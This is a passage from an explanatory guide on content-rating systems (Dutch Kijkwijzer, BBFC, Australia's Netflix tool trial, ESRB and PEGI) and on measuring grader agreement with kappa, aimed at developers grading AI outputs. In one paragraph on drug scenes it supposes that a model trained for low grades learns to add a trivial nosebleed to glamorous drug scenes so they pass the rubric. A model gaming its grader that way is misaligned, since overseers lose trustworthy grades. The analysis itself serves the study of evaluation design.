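This method costs the board less because the company's employee does the viewing. IARC goes further by having the game's developer, who already knows what is in it, answer the questions. Australia regulates the classification tools more than the individual answers. According to Australian Classification's *Develop and use a classification tool*, the minister must approve each tool, and officials first test its decisions against the national criteria. A tool must also be able to refuse classification, so a developer's answers can lead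 to a ban without anyone at the Board playing the game.

A questionnaire can account for only the context that its questions cover. On the 2004 form, a coder who identified a production as a slapstick cartoon, such as *Tom & Jerry*, skipped all the remaining questions. A coder who noticed a racist caricature in such a cartoon would never have reached the question about discrimination, so the caricature could not have affected the rating even if the coder answered everything correctly.

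Coders can also get the facts wrong. The slapstick question depends on the word "all", so a coder who forgets one realistic beating in a two-hour comedy gives the wrong answer, and the program applies its rule to it. Coders don't choose the age themselves, but they can still be tempted to lower it, because a Dutch broadcaster can show a 12 two hours earlier in the evening than a 16. An experienced coder can work out which answer leads to each rating. NICAM's random checks can catch both problems.

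### Companies that rate their own catalogues

Some streaming services now produce official ratings themselves. Netflix has done so with the BBFC for more than five years, and Prime Video moved to the same arrangement in July 2025 after a 12-month pilot. The BBFC regularly trains Prime Video's staff and audits their decisions. HBO Max is due to start rating its future releases in the same way.

Australia has approved classification tools from Netflix and Amazon as well as IARC's. Companies can also use accredited classifiers, people with approved training who can classify a film or game without sending it to the Board. A tool's decision legally counts as the Board's own. Companies cannot keep these decisions out of the public database, so a company that needs to keep a title confidential has to use an accredited classifier or apply to the Board.

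Self-rating lets a board cover far more material than its own staff could watch. The company pays for the viewing, and its staff can consider as much context as a board's officers if they watch the whole work. But the company has a commercial interest in the rating, which could bias its judgment. The BBFC says film distributors often want a lower rating because it can bring a larger audience, although some prefer an 18 to a 15 for a horror film because it signals strong content. A subscription service may care less because it doesn't sell tickets to individual films, but a lower rating still lets it offer a series to more households with children.

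How well an audit controls that interest depends on how many ratings the auditor checks and who chooses which ones. The BBFC's announcement about Prime Video includes a promise of "the highest levels of accuracy" but no error rate. According to the announcement, 77% of parents had more confidence in Netflix's ratings when they knew the ratings were based on BBFC standards. That is evidence of the BBFC's good reputation, which a service could benefit from even if its own ratings were poor.

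The auditor has a financial interest too. The BBFC depends on fees from the companies whose content it classifies, and streaming services use its ratings voluntarily, so it could lose a customer by being too strict. An AI company that hires an outside firm to check its grades creates the same problem unless the firm can publish unwelcome results and still get paid.

### Software that marks scenes for people

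In 2023 the BBFC began building an AI tool with Amazon Web Services to identify content issues. The BBFC reported 80% accuracy in early tests and a possible time saving of 60%.

The BBFC's *Harnessing 110 years of insights*, a talk the two organisations gave that November, describes how the prototype worked. The developers trained it on material from more than 1,600 films, which the BBFC's officers had already tagged. The software cut a film into 30-second clips and analysed the pictures, the sound and a transcript of the speech. It predicted how strong each clip was in six categories, such as violence and discrimination, and checked the transcript against a list of swear words.

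The software wrongly predicted "very strong violence" for a scene in the science-fiction horror film *Significant Other* (2022) in which a character pokes a stick into some goo while a bird screams. The developers thought it had probably mistaken the scene for a stabbing. Pauline Ting, a data scientist at Amazon Web Services, said the tool was good at recognising clips with no issue and clips with extreme violence, but struggled to separate moderate violence from strong. Her example was an attack on the main character, which gets a higher rating if it happens in the character's own home. A 30-second clip may not show whose home it is.

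This is a serious weakness, since the difference between moderate and strong violence can separate a 12A from a 15. We can't tell how serious from the 80% figure, because the BBFC's announcement does not define accuracy. Suppose a two-hour film contains 240 clips, of which 24 are violent. The software flags 18 of the violent clips and 42 harmless ones, and correctly passes the other 174 harmless clips. It is right about 192 clips, or 80%, although it has missed a quarter of the violent clips and most of its flags are false alarms. Software that never flagged anything would be right about 90% of the clips, because 216 of them are harmless.

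The BBFC's later announcements give no newer accuracy figure. The trade magazine Broadcast reported that the BBFC tested the technology against its nine main content issues before the HBO Max project, but the report includes no results. The BBFC received a government grant of £988,856 to turn its prototype, now called Mira, into a finished product by 30 September 2026. Mira records the strength and timing of each issue, and the BBFC says it reduces human error by spotting details that people could miss. That may be true, but nobody outside the BBFC can compare Mira with a compliance officer without figures for missed scenes and false alarms.

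The claimed time saving is also hard to assess. Roseveare (2026), in *BBFC deploys AI tool to classify HBO Max library*, reports that the BBFC finished the catalogue in six months. That is calendar time, whereas the BBFC's estimate of 1,570 working days without the tool measures labour. Six months contain about 125 working days, so 12 or 13 officers could have done the job in that time without AI. Calculating how much work the software saved would require the total number of days officers spent on the project.

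It is also unclear from the announcements whether officers watched every title in full. If they looked only at flagged scenes, they could correct false alarms but not find what the software had missed. In the example above, no person would see six violent clips. A developer that uses a model to choose which outputs people read has the same problem, and can measure how much the model misses by also giving its graders some unflagged outputs.

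The BBFC has another tool, CLEARD, that divides the work the other way round. In a pilot launched by the BBFC (2025), an expert watches a programme once and records what it contains, and software uses the record to produce ratings for several countries. Because a person watches the programme, the software can't mistake goo for a body, but it can use only what the expert recorded. If the expert missed some blasphemy, the rating would be too low for any country that gives higher ratings for it. Minutes of a BBFC (2023) meeting describe an earlier version of CLEARD as more accurate than before, again without giving a figure.

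### One overall judgement or many narrow questions

An AI developer can give human or model graders a policy and ask for one overall grade, as CARA does with its raters. Or it can give them a rubric, a list of narrow questions, and calculate the grade from their answers by a fixed rule, as Kijkwijzer does. For violence, the questions might include whether anyone is injured, whether the text describes the wound and whether the victim shows pain.

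A rubric makes disagreements easier to resolve. If one grader gives a war scene a 2 and another gives it a 3, the developer knows only that they differ. If the graders answered separate questions about the scene, the developer may find that one of them overlooked a sentence about the wound. The developer can also change the rule that turns answers into grades and recalculate old grades from the stored answers, as long as the original questions covered everything the new rule uses.

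But a long list of questions creates more chances for error. Suppose a rubric has 20 questions, a single yes raises the grade, and graders wrongly answer yes to each question 2% of the time. If the errors are independent, a completely harmless reply has about a 33% chance of at least one false yes. Graders could reduce these errors by quoting the passage that supports each yes, so that someone else can check it.

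An overall judgement works better than a questionnaire for content nobody foresaw. In one invented example, an AI writes a story in which a man calmly tells a child what he will do to her dog if she talks to the police. Nobody gets hurt, no wound is described, and the story stops before the child reacts, so the answer to all three questions above is no, but any parent on a panel would see that the scene is cruel.

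### Turning glamour into factual questions

The balcony scene shows how much context a questionnaire can leave out. NICAM's 2004 form counted soft drugs only when their use was excessive, so a single shared joint would probably not have counted, however the film presented it. If the two friends had used cocaine instead, the coder would have had to answer two more questions.

The first is whether the production presents the drug use "in a favourable light", meaning that it clearly treats it as good and as having only positive effects. If not, the coder records whether there is an explicit warning, meaning a clear statement that such drug use is not good. A literal reading gives these answers:

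| Version | Favourable light? | Explicit warning? | What the answers leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautionary | No | No | The daughter's disappointment, since nobody states the lesson |
| Comic | Probably no | No | The fun the friends are having |
| Glamorised | Yes | Not needed | How attractive the music and slow motion make it |
| Instructional | No | No | The steps that a viewer could copy |

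The questions let a coder identify the glamorised version, which Kijkwijzer would now rate 16. But the coder has to give the same answers for a sad story about a neglected child, a farce about pizza and a lesson in using cocaine, even if they see the difference.

The answers are also easy to manipulate. If one of the glamorous friends has a brief nosebleed, the drug no longer has "only" positive effects, so the answer changes to no. A film-maker might add a nosebleed to get a lower rating. A model trained to get low grades under this rule could learn to add one to every glamorous drug scene without making the scenes any less attractive.

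A developer could ask better questions, such as whether a character gains something he wants from the drug, whether anyone suffers lasting harm and whether the text contains steps that a reader could follow. The last question would catch the lesson, and graders could answer it fairly objectively by looking for quantities and methods. But they would have to decide whether a missed school play is lasting harm, so they would still need some of the judgement that the questionnaire was supposed to remove.

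For this reason, narrow questions suit the scale for dangerous help better than the scale for harm to the reader. To grade harm to the reader, a developer could use a rubric for most outputs and have a panel give overall grades to a random sample. If the cocaine farce scores 1 on the rubric and most of the panel gives it a 3, the panel's reasons should show which question the rubric is missing.

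## Measuring agreement, and what the boards' figures show

Before a developer relies on a panel, a questionnaire or a model to grade its outputs, it needs to know how often another grader would give the same grades. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items that two graders put at the same level. If they grade 100 chatbot replies and match on 92, their agreement is 92%.

Agreement of 92% between two graders may mean very little if most of the replies are harmless. Suppose each grader marks five of 100 replies as violent, but only one reply is on both lists. Each has marked four that the other passed, so they disagree about eight replies and agree about 92. Neither grader marked 91 of those 92. Their agreement is 92% even though, when one finds violence, the other usually doesn't.

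### Kappa and weighted kappa

Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, allows for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the share of items one grader put at each level times the share the other grader put there, added up across all levels. In the example, each grader calls 5% of replies violent and 95% harmless. Two people who assigned those labels at random, in the same proportions, would agree on 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 of the replies, or 90.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, so these graders agree only slightly more than they would by chance.

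Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements alike. On the Australian scale, a G against a PG counts the same as a G against an R18+, although the second is a far worse mistake. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a size:

weighted kappa = 1 − (total observed disagreement ÷ total disagreement expected by chance)

With linear weights, the size of a disagreement is the number of levels between the two grades. With squared weights, that number is squared, so a gap of three levels counts nine times as much as a gap of one. Squared weights make agreement look better when graders often differ by one level and seldom by more. That is fine if small differences are harmless, but if a developer blocks everything above grade 2, the difference between a 2 and a 3 determines whether a reply is blocked.

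### The Australian trial of Netflix's tool

The Australian government published enough detail about one trial for anybody to calculate these figures. From December 2016 to May 2018 it tested software that Netflix had built to rate its own films and series under Australian rules. In the first phase, officials checked 119 titles, most of which they had picked to test particular changes, and Netflix adjusted the tool in response. For the final evaluation they drew 127 titles at random from the 473 that the tool had rated between 8 November and 31 December 2017. Australian Classification's *Report on the Pilot of the Netflix Classification Tool* (2018) lists both ratings for every title, which gives this table:

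| Tool's rating | Board: G | Board: PG | Board: M | Board: MA15+ | Board: R18+ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| PG | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| M | 0 | 3 | 49 | 4 | 0 | 56 |
| MA15+ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 30 | 0 | 31 |
| R18+ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 34 | 50 | 35 | 0 | 127 |

The tool matched the Board on 117 titles, or 92%. Of the other ten, it rated five one level too high and five one level too low.

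To find the chance agreement, we multiply the two totals for each level, add the results and divide by 127 squared, which gives (9 × 8 + 30 × 34 + 56 × 50 + 31 × 35 + 1 × 0) ÷ 16,129, or about 0.309. Kappa is then (0.921 − 0.309) ÷ (1 − 0.309), or about 0.89. The two imaginary graders who looked for violence also agreed 92% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.16. Kappa is higher for Netflix because its titles were spread over four levels, so the tool could not have matched the Board nearly so often by luck.

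Weighted kappa is higher still. The ten disagreements total ten levels, while chance would produce about 121, so linearly weighted kappa is 1 − 10 ÷ 121, or about 0.92. With squared weights, it is about 0.95.

These are excellent figures. How much they prove depends on how the Board arrived at its ratings and which titles were in the sample.

### How the Board judged the tool's ratings

A trained official watched each of the 127 titles and recommended a rating. The Board then received a detailed report, with the chance to watch the title, and decided whether the tool's decision matched its own, so it was not rating blind. People who are asked whether an M is right may accept it even if they would have chosen MA15+ on a blank form. This is most likely with borderline titles, where a tool and a board are also most likely to differ. The method could therefore have raised the agreement, though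 the size of the effect can't be worked out from the trial's own figures.

The trial did accidentally produce the material for a blind comparison. Netflix's tool was supposed to skip anything the Board had already rated, but Australian Classification found that 51 of the tool's 2,473 decisions during the trial were for such films. The Board had rated these films first, so the tool's answers could not have influenced it. If Netflix hadn't used the Board's ratings either, officials could have compared the two sets as a small, clean test. Some of the Board's ratings may have been old enough to reflect earlier standards, but officials could have excluded those. The published evaluation treats the 51 films only as a fault for Netflix to fix.

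The government's main measure also made the tool look somewhat better than a plain count of matches would. A decision counted as "broadly consistent" with the Board's if it had suitable consumer advice and either the same rating or, in a borderline case, a rating one level higher. A rating one level lower never qualified, on the grounds that it would not protect viewers adequately. Of the 127 decisions, 118 (93%) were broadly consistent. All five higher ratings passed. The nine failures were the five lower ratings and four decisions with the right rating but the wrong advice.

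A government can reasonably worry more about ratings that are too low than about ratings that are too high. But Australian Classification describes a borderline case as one where the arguments for the higher and the lower rating are equally valid. If so, a tool that picks the lower rating has judged no worse than one that picks the higher. The rule therefore measures caution as well as agreement, and it gives a company a reason to make its software err towards higher ratings.

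Ratings that are too high are also a problem, because parents who see many of them may start to ignore ratings. In a later check, the tool rated a season of *David Attenborough's Natural Curiosities* PG for "predatory animal behaviour", and the Board changed it to G.

### The levels that the sample missed

The 127 titles don't show how well the tool handles the most serious content. The Board rated none of them R18+, and none warranted Refused Classification. The tool rated one title R18+, the first part of the Spanish heist series *La casa de papel*, but the Board lowered it to MA15+.

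The government required the tool to show an "ability to refuse classification", and judged this by checking that the tool had passed nothing the Board would have banned. Netflix says it doesn't carry such material, so the tool met the requirement without having to refuse anything. Officials could have tested this ability directly by giving the tool a few films that the Board had already banned.

Random samples have this weakness whenever serious content is rare. The government had calculated that 117 titles would give a margin of error of five percentage points with 90% confidence, but that margin applies to the overall share of correct decisions, not to a level with no titles in it. If one chatbot reply in a thousand deserves the top grade, a random sample of 127 replies has only about a 12% chance of containing one. A developer has to add severe examples on purpose and report their results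 separately, since mixing them into the random sample would distort the overall figure.

### The follow-up, in which the Board watched every title

The minister approved the tool in October 2018, and the government then checked a sample of the 2,027 decisions the tool made that year. This time the Board watched each title itself. Australian Classification's *Monitoring program for the Netflix Classification Tool 2018–19* (2019) gives the results for 66 randomly selected titles. Kappa for these titles is calculated as before.

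| Measure | Trial (127 titles) | Follow-up (66 titles) |
|---|---|---|
| Same rating as the Board | 117 (92%) | 49 (74%) |
| Tool one level too high | 5 (4%) | 13 (20%) |
| Tool one level too low | 5 (4%) | 4 (6%) |
| Same or one level higher | 96% | 94% |
| "Broadly consistent" | 93% | 89% |
| Kappa | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| Weighted kappa (linear) | 0.92 | 0.67 |

The government emphasised the fourth and fifth rows, where little changed. It suggested that the fall from 93% to 89% might be due to the smaller sample, and a difference of that size could easily be chance. But the share of exact matches fell from 92% to 74%. If the tool had been equally good both times, a gap that wide would occur by chance only about once in a thousand trials. Most of this change doesn't show up in the measures the government favoured, because nearly all the extra errors were ratings that were too high, which count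 as successes under those measures.

The requirement that a higher rating be borderline made no difference in practice. The tool rated 18 randomly chosen titles too high across the two samples, and 17 of them counted as broadly consistent. The other, the series *Chasing Perfection*, failed because the tool's advice mentioned violence that the series did not contain.

The change in the Board's method is one plausible reason for the fall. Board members who watch a film and choose a rating themselves are less likely to defer to the software than members who read a report on whether the software was right. However, Netflix had also kept adjusting the tool, and the second sample contained different titles, so nobody can say how much each change contributed to the fall. The Board may also have known the tool's rating when it watched the titles, in which case agreement between independent ratings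 could be lower than 74%.

The mix of titles explains a little of the fall in kappa. The Board rated 52% of the second sample M, compared with 39% of the first. Chance agreement rises when more titles share a level, and here it rose from 31% to 39%. With the first sample's chance agreement, the second kappa would have been about 0.63 instead of 0.58, still far below 0.89.

In the follow-up, the tool rated 10 of the Board's 23 G and PG titles too high and three of the nine MA15+ titles too low. Both kinds of error moved titles towards M, a pattern that a single figure can't show. Software and people may both settle on the middle of a scale in uncertain cases.

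The three low ratings matter most because MA15+ is the first level with a legal age restriction. The tool's decision on whether to restrict a title matched the Board's for 60 of the 66 titles (91%), but a tool that never restricted anything would have matched for 57 (86%). Netflix's tool restricted six of the nine titles that the Board restricted, plus three that the Board rated M. Nine titles are too few to estimate the true miss rate precisely, and it could be well above or below a third. In the trial, the tool missed four of 35 restricted titles.

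The government also looked at 11 titles that it had not chosen at random, including the only three that the Board rated R18+. The tool gave two of those three the same rating. It rated the third, the film *White Girl*, MA15+ with seven items of consumer advice. The length of that list was one reason the Board had asked to see the film.

### Agreement on the reasons for a rating

The Board agreed with the tool's consumer advice much less often than with its ratings. In the follow-up it replaced 53 of the 66 decisions, 36 of them only because of the advice. Over the whole trial it had changed 147 of the 252 decisions it examined, and 104 of those changes concerned the advice alone.

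Many of the changes were trivial. For instance, the tool wrote "strong" before every item, where the Board would write it once. Australian Classification argues that the changes reflect the Board's habits rather than any fault in the tool's decisions, but that is too generous to the tool in some cases. The Board and the tool gave the second season of *13 Reasons Why* the same rating but disagreed about severity. The Board removed the warning about strong sex scenes because it judged that they were not strong.

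In the follow-up, the tool and the Board gave some titles the same rating for different reasons. Both rated the second season of the crime drama *Marcella* MA15+, but the tool cited strong violence, blood and gore, while the Board cited strong themes. The tool also warned of violence in two titles that had none and of a drug reference in a third that had none. A count of matching ratings would show only one of these three errors, because the tool still gave the other two titles the right rating.

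A developer that grades several elements should calculate agreement for each one as well as for the overall grade. Otherwise, two graders who both give a story a 3, one for its violence and the other for its sex scenes, will appear to agree. Nobody will notice the disagreement until someone uses the element grades to build a filter for sexual content.

### How often Dutch coders match the reference rating

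The Dutch figures come from Kijkwijzer's questionnaire system. In NICAM's yearly test, all of its roughly 300 coders rate the same film or television episode. Mulder and colleagues collected the results of these tests and of NICAM's random checks for 2015 to 2018:

| Measure | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coders who rated the test title correctly | 74% | 63% | 85% | 77% |
| Correct cinema ratings | 100% | 100% | 87% | 93% |
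| Correct television ratings | 90% | 92% | 90% | 86% |
| Correct video-on-demand ratings | 67% | 87% | 71% | 89% |
| All ratings changed after complaints | 0.57% | 0.49% | 0.23% | 0.36% |

"Correct" here means that a coder's answer matched NICAM's.

The yearly test comes closer than the Australian checks to showing how much trained people differ, because hundreds of them rate the same material. The regulator, the Commissariaat voor de Media, described the first test in *Metatoezicht NICAM* (2006). In 2005 every coder received a DVD with three extracts of 10 to 15 minutes. On the first extract, 97% of the coders gave the reference rating, but only 68% did on the second and 69% on the third.

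We can estimate from these figures how often two coders would agree with each other. If 68% of coders give the reference rating, two picked at random will both give it about 46% of the time (0.68 × 0.68). Agreement on a wrong rating would add at most about 10 percentage points (0.32 × 0.32), if all the remaining coders chose the same one. So two trained coders would have given the second extract the same rating about 46% to 56% of the time. For the first extract, the figure is about 94%.

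NICAM objected that extracts are unusually hard to rate. For example, the questionnaire asks whether something happens "often", which is difficult to judge from ten minutes of a film. NICAM switched to complete productions the following year, but the coders' results did not improve much. In 2016 only 63% of them matched the reference, so two coders picked at random would have agreed at most 53% of the time.

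NICAM also argued that the test can't show how many ratings are wrong in practice, and the regulator accepted this. They were right, since a third of the coders may misrate one difficult title but rate most everyday titles correctly. The rise from 63% in 2016 to 85% in 2017 also doesn't show that the coders got better, because the 2017 title may have been easier.

The test is more useful for finding out what goes wrong. In *Horen, zien en verkrijgen?*, a study for the Dutch justice ministry, Gosselt, van Hoof and colleagues (2008) explain that NICAM uses the results to identify difficult questions and gives them extra attention in training. The pattern of wrong answers would help identify the cause. If nearly all the coders who missed the reference rating chose the same alternative, the title was probably borderline, or the reference may have been wrong. If their answers were scattered, the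 questions were probably unclear.

Passing a training course doesn't guarantee agreement either. All 127 people who took NICAM's course in 2018 passed, but in that year's test 23% of coders got the rating wrong. NICAM makes coders who fail the yearly test retake it and bars those who skip it from rating. An AI developer that trains its graders once and never tests them again would miss such errors.

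### How accurate everyday Dutch ratings are

The random checks are better evidence about ordinary ratings. In 2006 the regulator applied what it called the usual limits for reliability, under which 90% or more was good, 80% to 90% was sufficient and anything less was insufficient. By those limits, cinema ratings in 2018 were good, and television and video on demand were sufficient. Video on demand had been insufficient in 2015 and 2017. The Australian tool's 74% in the follow-up would also have been insufficient.

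The accuracy of television ratings has improved very little. In 2005, 83% of the ratings that NICAM checked were correct, and the Commissariaat voor de Media wanted every score below 90% to improve by the following year. In 2018, the figure for television was 86%. In *Toekomst mediabeleid* (2020), the minister responsible for the media (Minister voor Basis- en Voortgezet Onderwijs en Media) nevertheless told parliament that the quality of the ratings was high, while acknowledging a slight decline for cinema and television since 2015.

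Some of the change from year to year may be noise. It is unclear how many titles each percentage is based on. If NICAM checked 30 cinema films a year, the drop from 100% to 87% would be four films. In 2019 NICAM and the regulator agreed on a random sample of 180 titles every two years, to detect results that differ from the running average by more than about six percentage points. That sample is large enough for an overall figure. But if NICAM divides it equally among cinema, television and video on demand, each will have only 60 titles, and a result of 90% will have a margin of error of nearly plus or minus eight points.

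A more basic problem with the regulator's limits is that they apply to raw percentages. If 80% of television programmes deserved the rating for all ages, a coder who gave it to everything without watching would count as sufficient, even though the kappa would be zero. Converting NICAM's percentages into kappas would require a table like the Australian one, which shows how many titles each side put at each level. The percentages also don't show whether the wrong ratings were too high or too low, which is probably the most important fact about those errors in a scheme meant to protect children.

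Accuracy figures for later years are hard to find, and they would not be directly comparable, because Kijkwijzer introduced a finer set of age levels in January 2020.

### Why complaints find so few errors

The last row of the Dutch table suggests far fewer errors than the others. In 2018, NICAM's members produced 8,092 ratings, and complaints led to changes in 29 of them, or 0.36%. Random checks that year found errors in 7% of cinema ratings, 11% of video-on-demand ratings and 14% of television ratings. Even if only 7% of all ratings were wrong, about 566 would have been wrong, and complaints would have corrected roughly one in 20 of those.

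The small share of ratings changed after complaints is weak evidence that the system works well, though Mulder and colleagues treat it as a sign that it does. To complain, a viewer has to see the programme, know the rules well enough to suspect a mistake and care enough to write to NICAM. A rating that is too high is especially unlikely to draw a complaint, because the parents who rely on it never see what they were warned about.

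The number of complaints also depends on things other than the quality of the ratings. It fell from 517 in 2004 to 293 in 2005, according to Gosselt and colleagues, and rose to 376 in 2006. The regulator pointed out that public arguments, such as one about violence on music channels, can make people more willing to complain. Many complaints aren't about ratings. In 2005 only a third were about an age rating, and almost as many were about programmes that viewers thought had aired too early in the evening.

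The Australian record has the same gap. The government received two complaints about the Netflix tool's decisions during the trial, in which the Board changed the ratings of 43 titles. It received two more in the months after the tool was approved, one of them about the first part of *Chilling Adventures of Sabrina*, which the Board then watched and left at MA15+. In the random sample of 66 titles, 17 had wrong ratings that nobody had complained about.

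Surveys of parents are no better at finding errors. The Dutch minister reported that 94% of parents in 2017 considered the age ratings fairly or completely reliable. In the same survey, only 60% said they often or always agreed with them. Neither satisfied users nor few complaints would prove that a developer's grades are accurate.

### How often a board would disagree with itself

All these comparisons treat the board's rating as correct, but the Australian Board's members sometimes disagree about a film, and the Classification Review Board can overturn the Board's decision. Neither report on the Netflix tool shows how often the Board's members disagreed about the sampled titles, so we can't compare the tool's 74% with how often the members agreed with each other.

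If two panels of Board members independently rated the same 66 titles and matched on 78%, the tool would be almost as close to the Board as a second panel of the Board, and Netflix could hardly improve it by copying the Board more closely. If the panels matched on 98%, the tool would be making many mistakes that trained people do not make. The government recommended keeping the tool without knowing which figure was closer to the panels' actual rate of agreement.

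The Dutch coder test is the closest either country's reports come to such a study. But it uses only one title a year, so nobody can calculate a kappa from it, because chance agreement depends on how graders spread many titles over the scale. It also compares the companies' coders with NICAM, not NICAM's own staff with one another, and those staff might disagree about the reference rating.

CARA already has suitable data in its raters' preliminary ballots, which it keeps confidential.

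A developer can collect its own data more cheaply than a film board can. It could have two groups of its most experienced graders grade the same few hundred replies, with severe ones added, without seeing the other group's grades. If the groups agree with a kappa of 0.7, a model grader that reaches 0.65 against either group is close to the best the policy allows. To raise agreement much further, the developer would first have to rewrite the parts of the policy on which its experts disagree.

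## Where ratings diverge: between countries, over time and between producers

Even if two panels of the same board agreed on nearly every film, their agreement wouldn't show whether a foreign board would give the same ratings or whether their own board would have given them twenty years ago. It also wouldn't show whether the board treats a small distributor's film like a large studio's.

### The same title in different countries

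Boards in two countries may rate a film differently because their publics object to different things, because their categories start at different ages, or because one board made a mistake. A count of mismatches doesn't show which cause is responsible. *Rating the Rating Systems* (Kublenz-Gabriel, 2016) compares systems from around the world to find which agree most and what those systems have in common. But agreement with other countries is an unreliable measure of a board's quality, since a careful board may differ from all its neighbours because its public has different values.

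Dogruel and Joeckel (2013), in *Video game rating systems in the US and Europe*, compared the American ESRB, the European PEGI and Germany's USK, whose decisions need a government official's approval. They took the 50 best-selling games in Europe and in the United States for each year from 2008 to 2010, a total of 186 titles without duplicates. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two systems put the games in the same order, was 0.95 for the ESRB and PEGI, 0.87 for the ESRB and the USK, and 0.86 for PEGI and the USK.

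These rank correlations are high, but they don't reflect the ages at which each system sets its limits. *Call of Duty* and its first sequel got a Teen rating (13 and over) from the ESRB, a 16 from PEGI and an 18 from the USK. Yet the ESRB was the strictest of the three for 12-year-olds, rating 60% of the best sellers as suitable for them, compared with 67% for PEGI and 68% for the USK. At 13 it became the most lenient, because its Teen category starts at that age and raised its share to 74%, while the European shares stayed the same until 16. Much of the difference therefore comes from the ages at which the categories start.

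The real disagreement between ESRB and PEGI is in their content labels. For each kind of ESRB label, the table shows how many games carried it and how many of those also carried PEGI's label for violence or language.

| ESRB label | Games | Also labelled by PEGI |
|---|---|---|
| Intense violence | 32 | 32 |
| Violence | 37 | 34 |
| Cartoon violence | 29 | 11 |
| Strong language | 36 | 31 |
| Milder language | 45 | 14 |

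PEGI and the ESRB nearly always agree about strong content but often disagree about mild content. They hardly agree at all about sexual content. PEGI labelled only five games for it, and only one of those had a sexual label from the ESRB. *The Sims 2*, a game about running a household, got a Teen rating in the United States, a 7 from PEGI and no age restriction in Germany. Dogruel and Joeckel explain that Europeans don't regard a kiss between fully clothed adults as sexual content that needs a label. This looks like a difference of values, because random mistakes would not be so concentrated in one subject.

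Film boards differ in similar ways. *Comparing classifications 2010 & 2011* (2013), by New Zealand's Classification Office, examined 228 films. Of the 224 it could compare with Australia, 97 were restricted to people aged 16 and over in New Zealand but rated MA15+ in Australia, where younger children may watch with a parent. The Office attributes this to the two systems' principles, since Australia leaves more to parents at that level. The two boards could therefore have judged the impact of all 97 films identically and still rated them differently.

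The American R covers a much wider range. Eighteen films with an R had no age restriction in New Zealand, most likely because the two systems assess sexual content differently. Another 18, including *Saw 3D*, were limited to adults in New Zealand, although American children could see them with a parent.

Price, Palsson and Gentile used ratings for more than 1,000 films to estimate how much weight each country gives to different kinds of content when it assigns a mature rating. Among English-speaking countries, the United States gave the most weight to profanity and the least to violence. The United States and Asian countries gave the most weight to sex, while Scandinavian countries gave the least to sex and the most to violence. The researchers call the American approach puzzling, because the evidence of harm to children is strongest for violence.

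The emphasis on sex and profanity in American ratings is less puzzling if the ratings are supposed to follow parents' opinions. The Motion Picture Association's *American Parents' Views on Movie Ratings* (2026) reports how many of the 1,502 parents surveyed were very or extremely concerned about each kind of content. The average was 59% for sexual content, 45% for violence and 34% for profane language. The emphasis on sex therefore fits what parents say, but the emphasis on profanity fits less well. However, the language average includes some mild words, and only 43% of parents thought PG-13 was a suitable rating for a film containing the "F-word".

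The correlation between a country's film ratings and film content does not measure how strict the country is. If a country moved every film up one category, it would become stricter, but its correlation would stay the same. *Which countries care most about sex in movies?*, Follows's analysis of 5,918 films and 44 countries, found that ratings tracked sexual content more closely in Ireland, with a correlation of 0.53, than in France or Germany, both at 0.28. In a similar analysis of violence, Follows suggests that countries with low correlations have more lenient standards, which the correlations alone can't establish.

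### Mistakes that look like differences of values

The Dutch scheme uses foreign ratings to look for mistakes in its own. In 2004 a parents' association complained that ten films were rated too low. According to Steenmeijer's *Netherlands* (2004), the responsible minister found no sign of inaccuracy but wanted international comparisons to reveal the system's weak spots. NICAM now compares its ratings of 48 films a year with those from Germany, Britain, Austria, Denmark and Sweden, and reviews any film it rated differently. Mulder and colleagues report that these reviews have never led NICAM to change a rating, because it judged its own rating appropriate each time.

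That record is a little too good, given that NICAM's own random checks found errors in 13% of cinema ratings in 2017 and 7% in 2018. If the 48 films were typical, about six had the wrong rating in the first year and three in the second. Perhaps companies rate well-known films more carefully, or had already corrected the mistakes. But NICAM also decides for itself whether differences between the rating systems explain a mismatch, and they could explain almost any. Mulder and colleagues point out that foreign boards consider context and suitability, and sometimes have different standards for sex and violence, whereas Kijkwijzer considers only possible harm.

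NICAM could test the explanation by having a second coder fill in the questionnaire for the film without knowing the first coder's answers. If the second coder gives the same answers, the difference between the Dutch and Swedish ratings probably comes from the Dutch rule. If the answers change, one of the coders made a mistake.

### One global standard or several

A developer whose chatbot works in 50 countries has to decide whose standards its grades follow, and standards can also differ between groups within one country. Averaging the grades is a poor solution. If graders in one country give a scene of passionate kissing a 0 and graders in another give it a 2, the average of 1 describes neither country's view. The disagreement will also look like carelessness to anyone who doesn't know where the graders live.

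It would be better to record what the text contains once and apply a separate rule for each country, much as the BBFC's CLEARD tool does for television. This works only if the record is detailed enough. If a couple kiss but keep their clothes on, a grader who writes "no sexual content" has already applied a European standard. The record then omits the kiss, so an American rule can't take it into account.

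Standards for grading outputs that help someone cause serious harm need to vary much less between countries. A method for making a nerve agent works equally well in Stockholm and Singapore, so a developer can reasonably apply one global standard to such content.

### The same rating at different times

A board's standards can also loosen over time, so that a rating gradually permits stronger content, which researchers call "ratings creep." Thompson and Yokota, in *Violence, Sex, and Profanity in Films*, looked for it in American films released between 1992 and 2003. They combined the official ratings with scores from Kids-in-Mind, a website that grades films separately for violence, sex and profanity, and with information from Screen It!, a similar service. They found that films with the same rating had significantly stronger content in later years.

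The change differed by rating. According to The Harvard Crimson's *HSPH Finds Movies More Violent*, the study covered 1,906 films. Violence and sex increased in PG films; violence, sex and profanity increased in PG-13 films; and only sex and profanity increased in R-rated films.

Jack Valenti, who developed the rating system in 1968, told the newspaper that the study was "deeply flawed" because it assumed that every decade was the same. He had a point, because if American parents became more relaxed about swearing and CARA's raters did not, the ratings would stop predicting what parents think. But this defence requires evidence that parents' views changed first, since otherwise the board could justify any loosening by saying that society had changed.

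The study also depends on the websites scoring films by the same standard throughout. If Kids-in-Mind had become stricter, films would have seemed to get worse even if their content had not changed. The two websites' scores agreed well, so a change in scoring at only one of them is a less likely explanation, but both could have shifted together.

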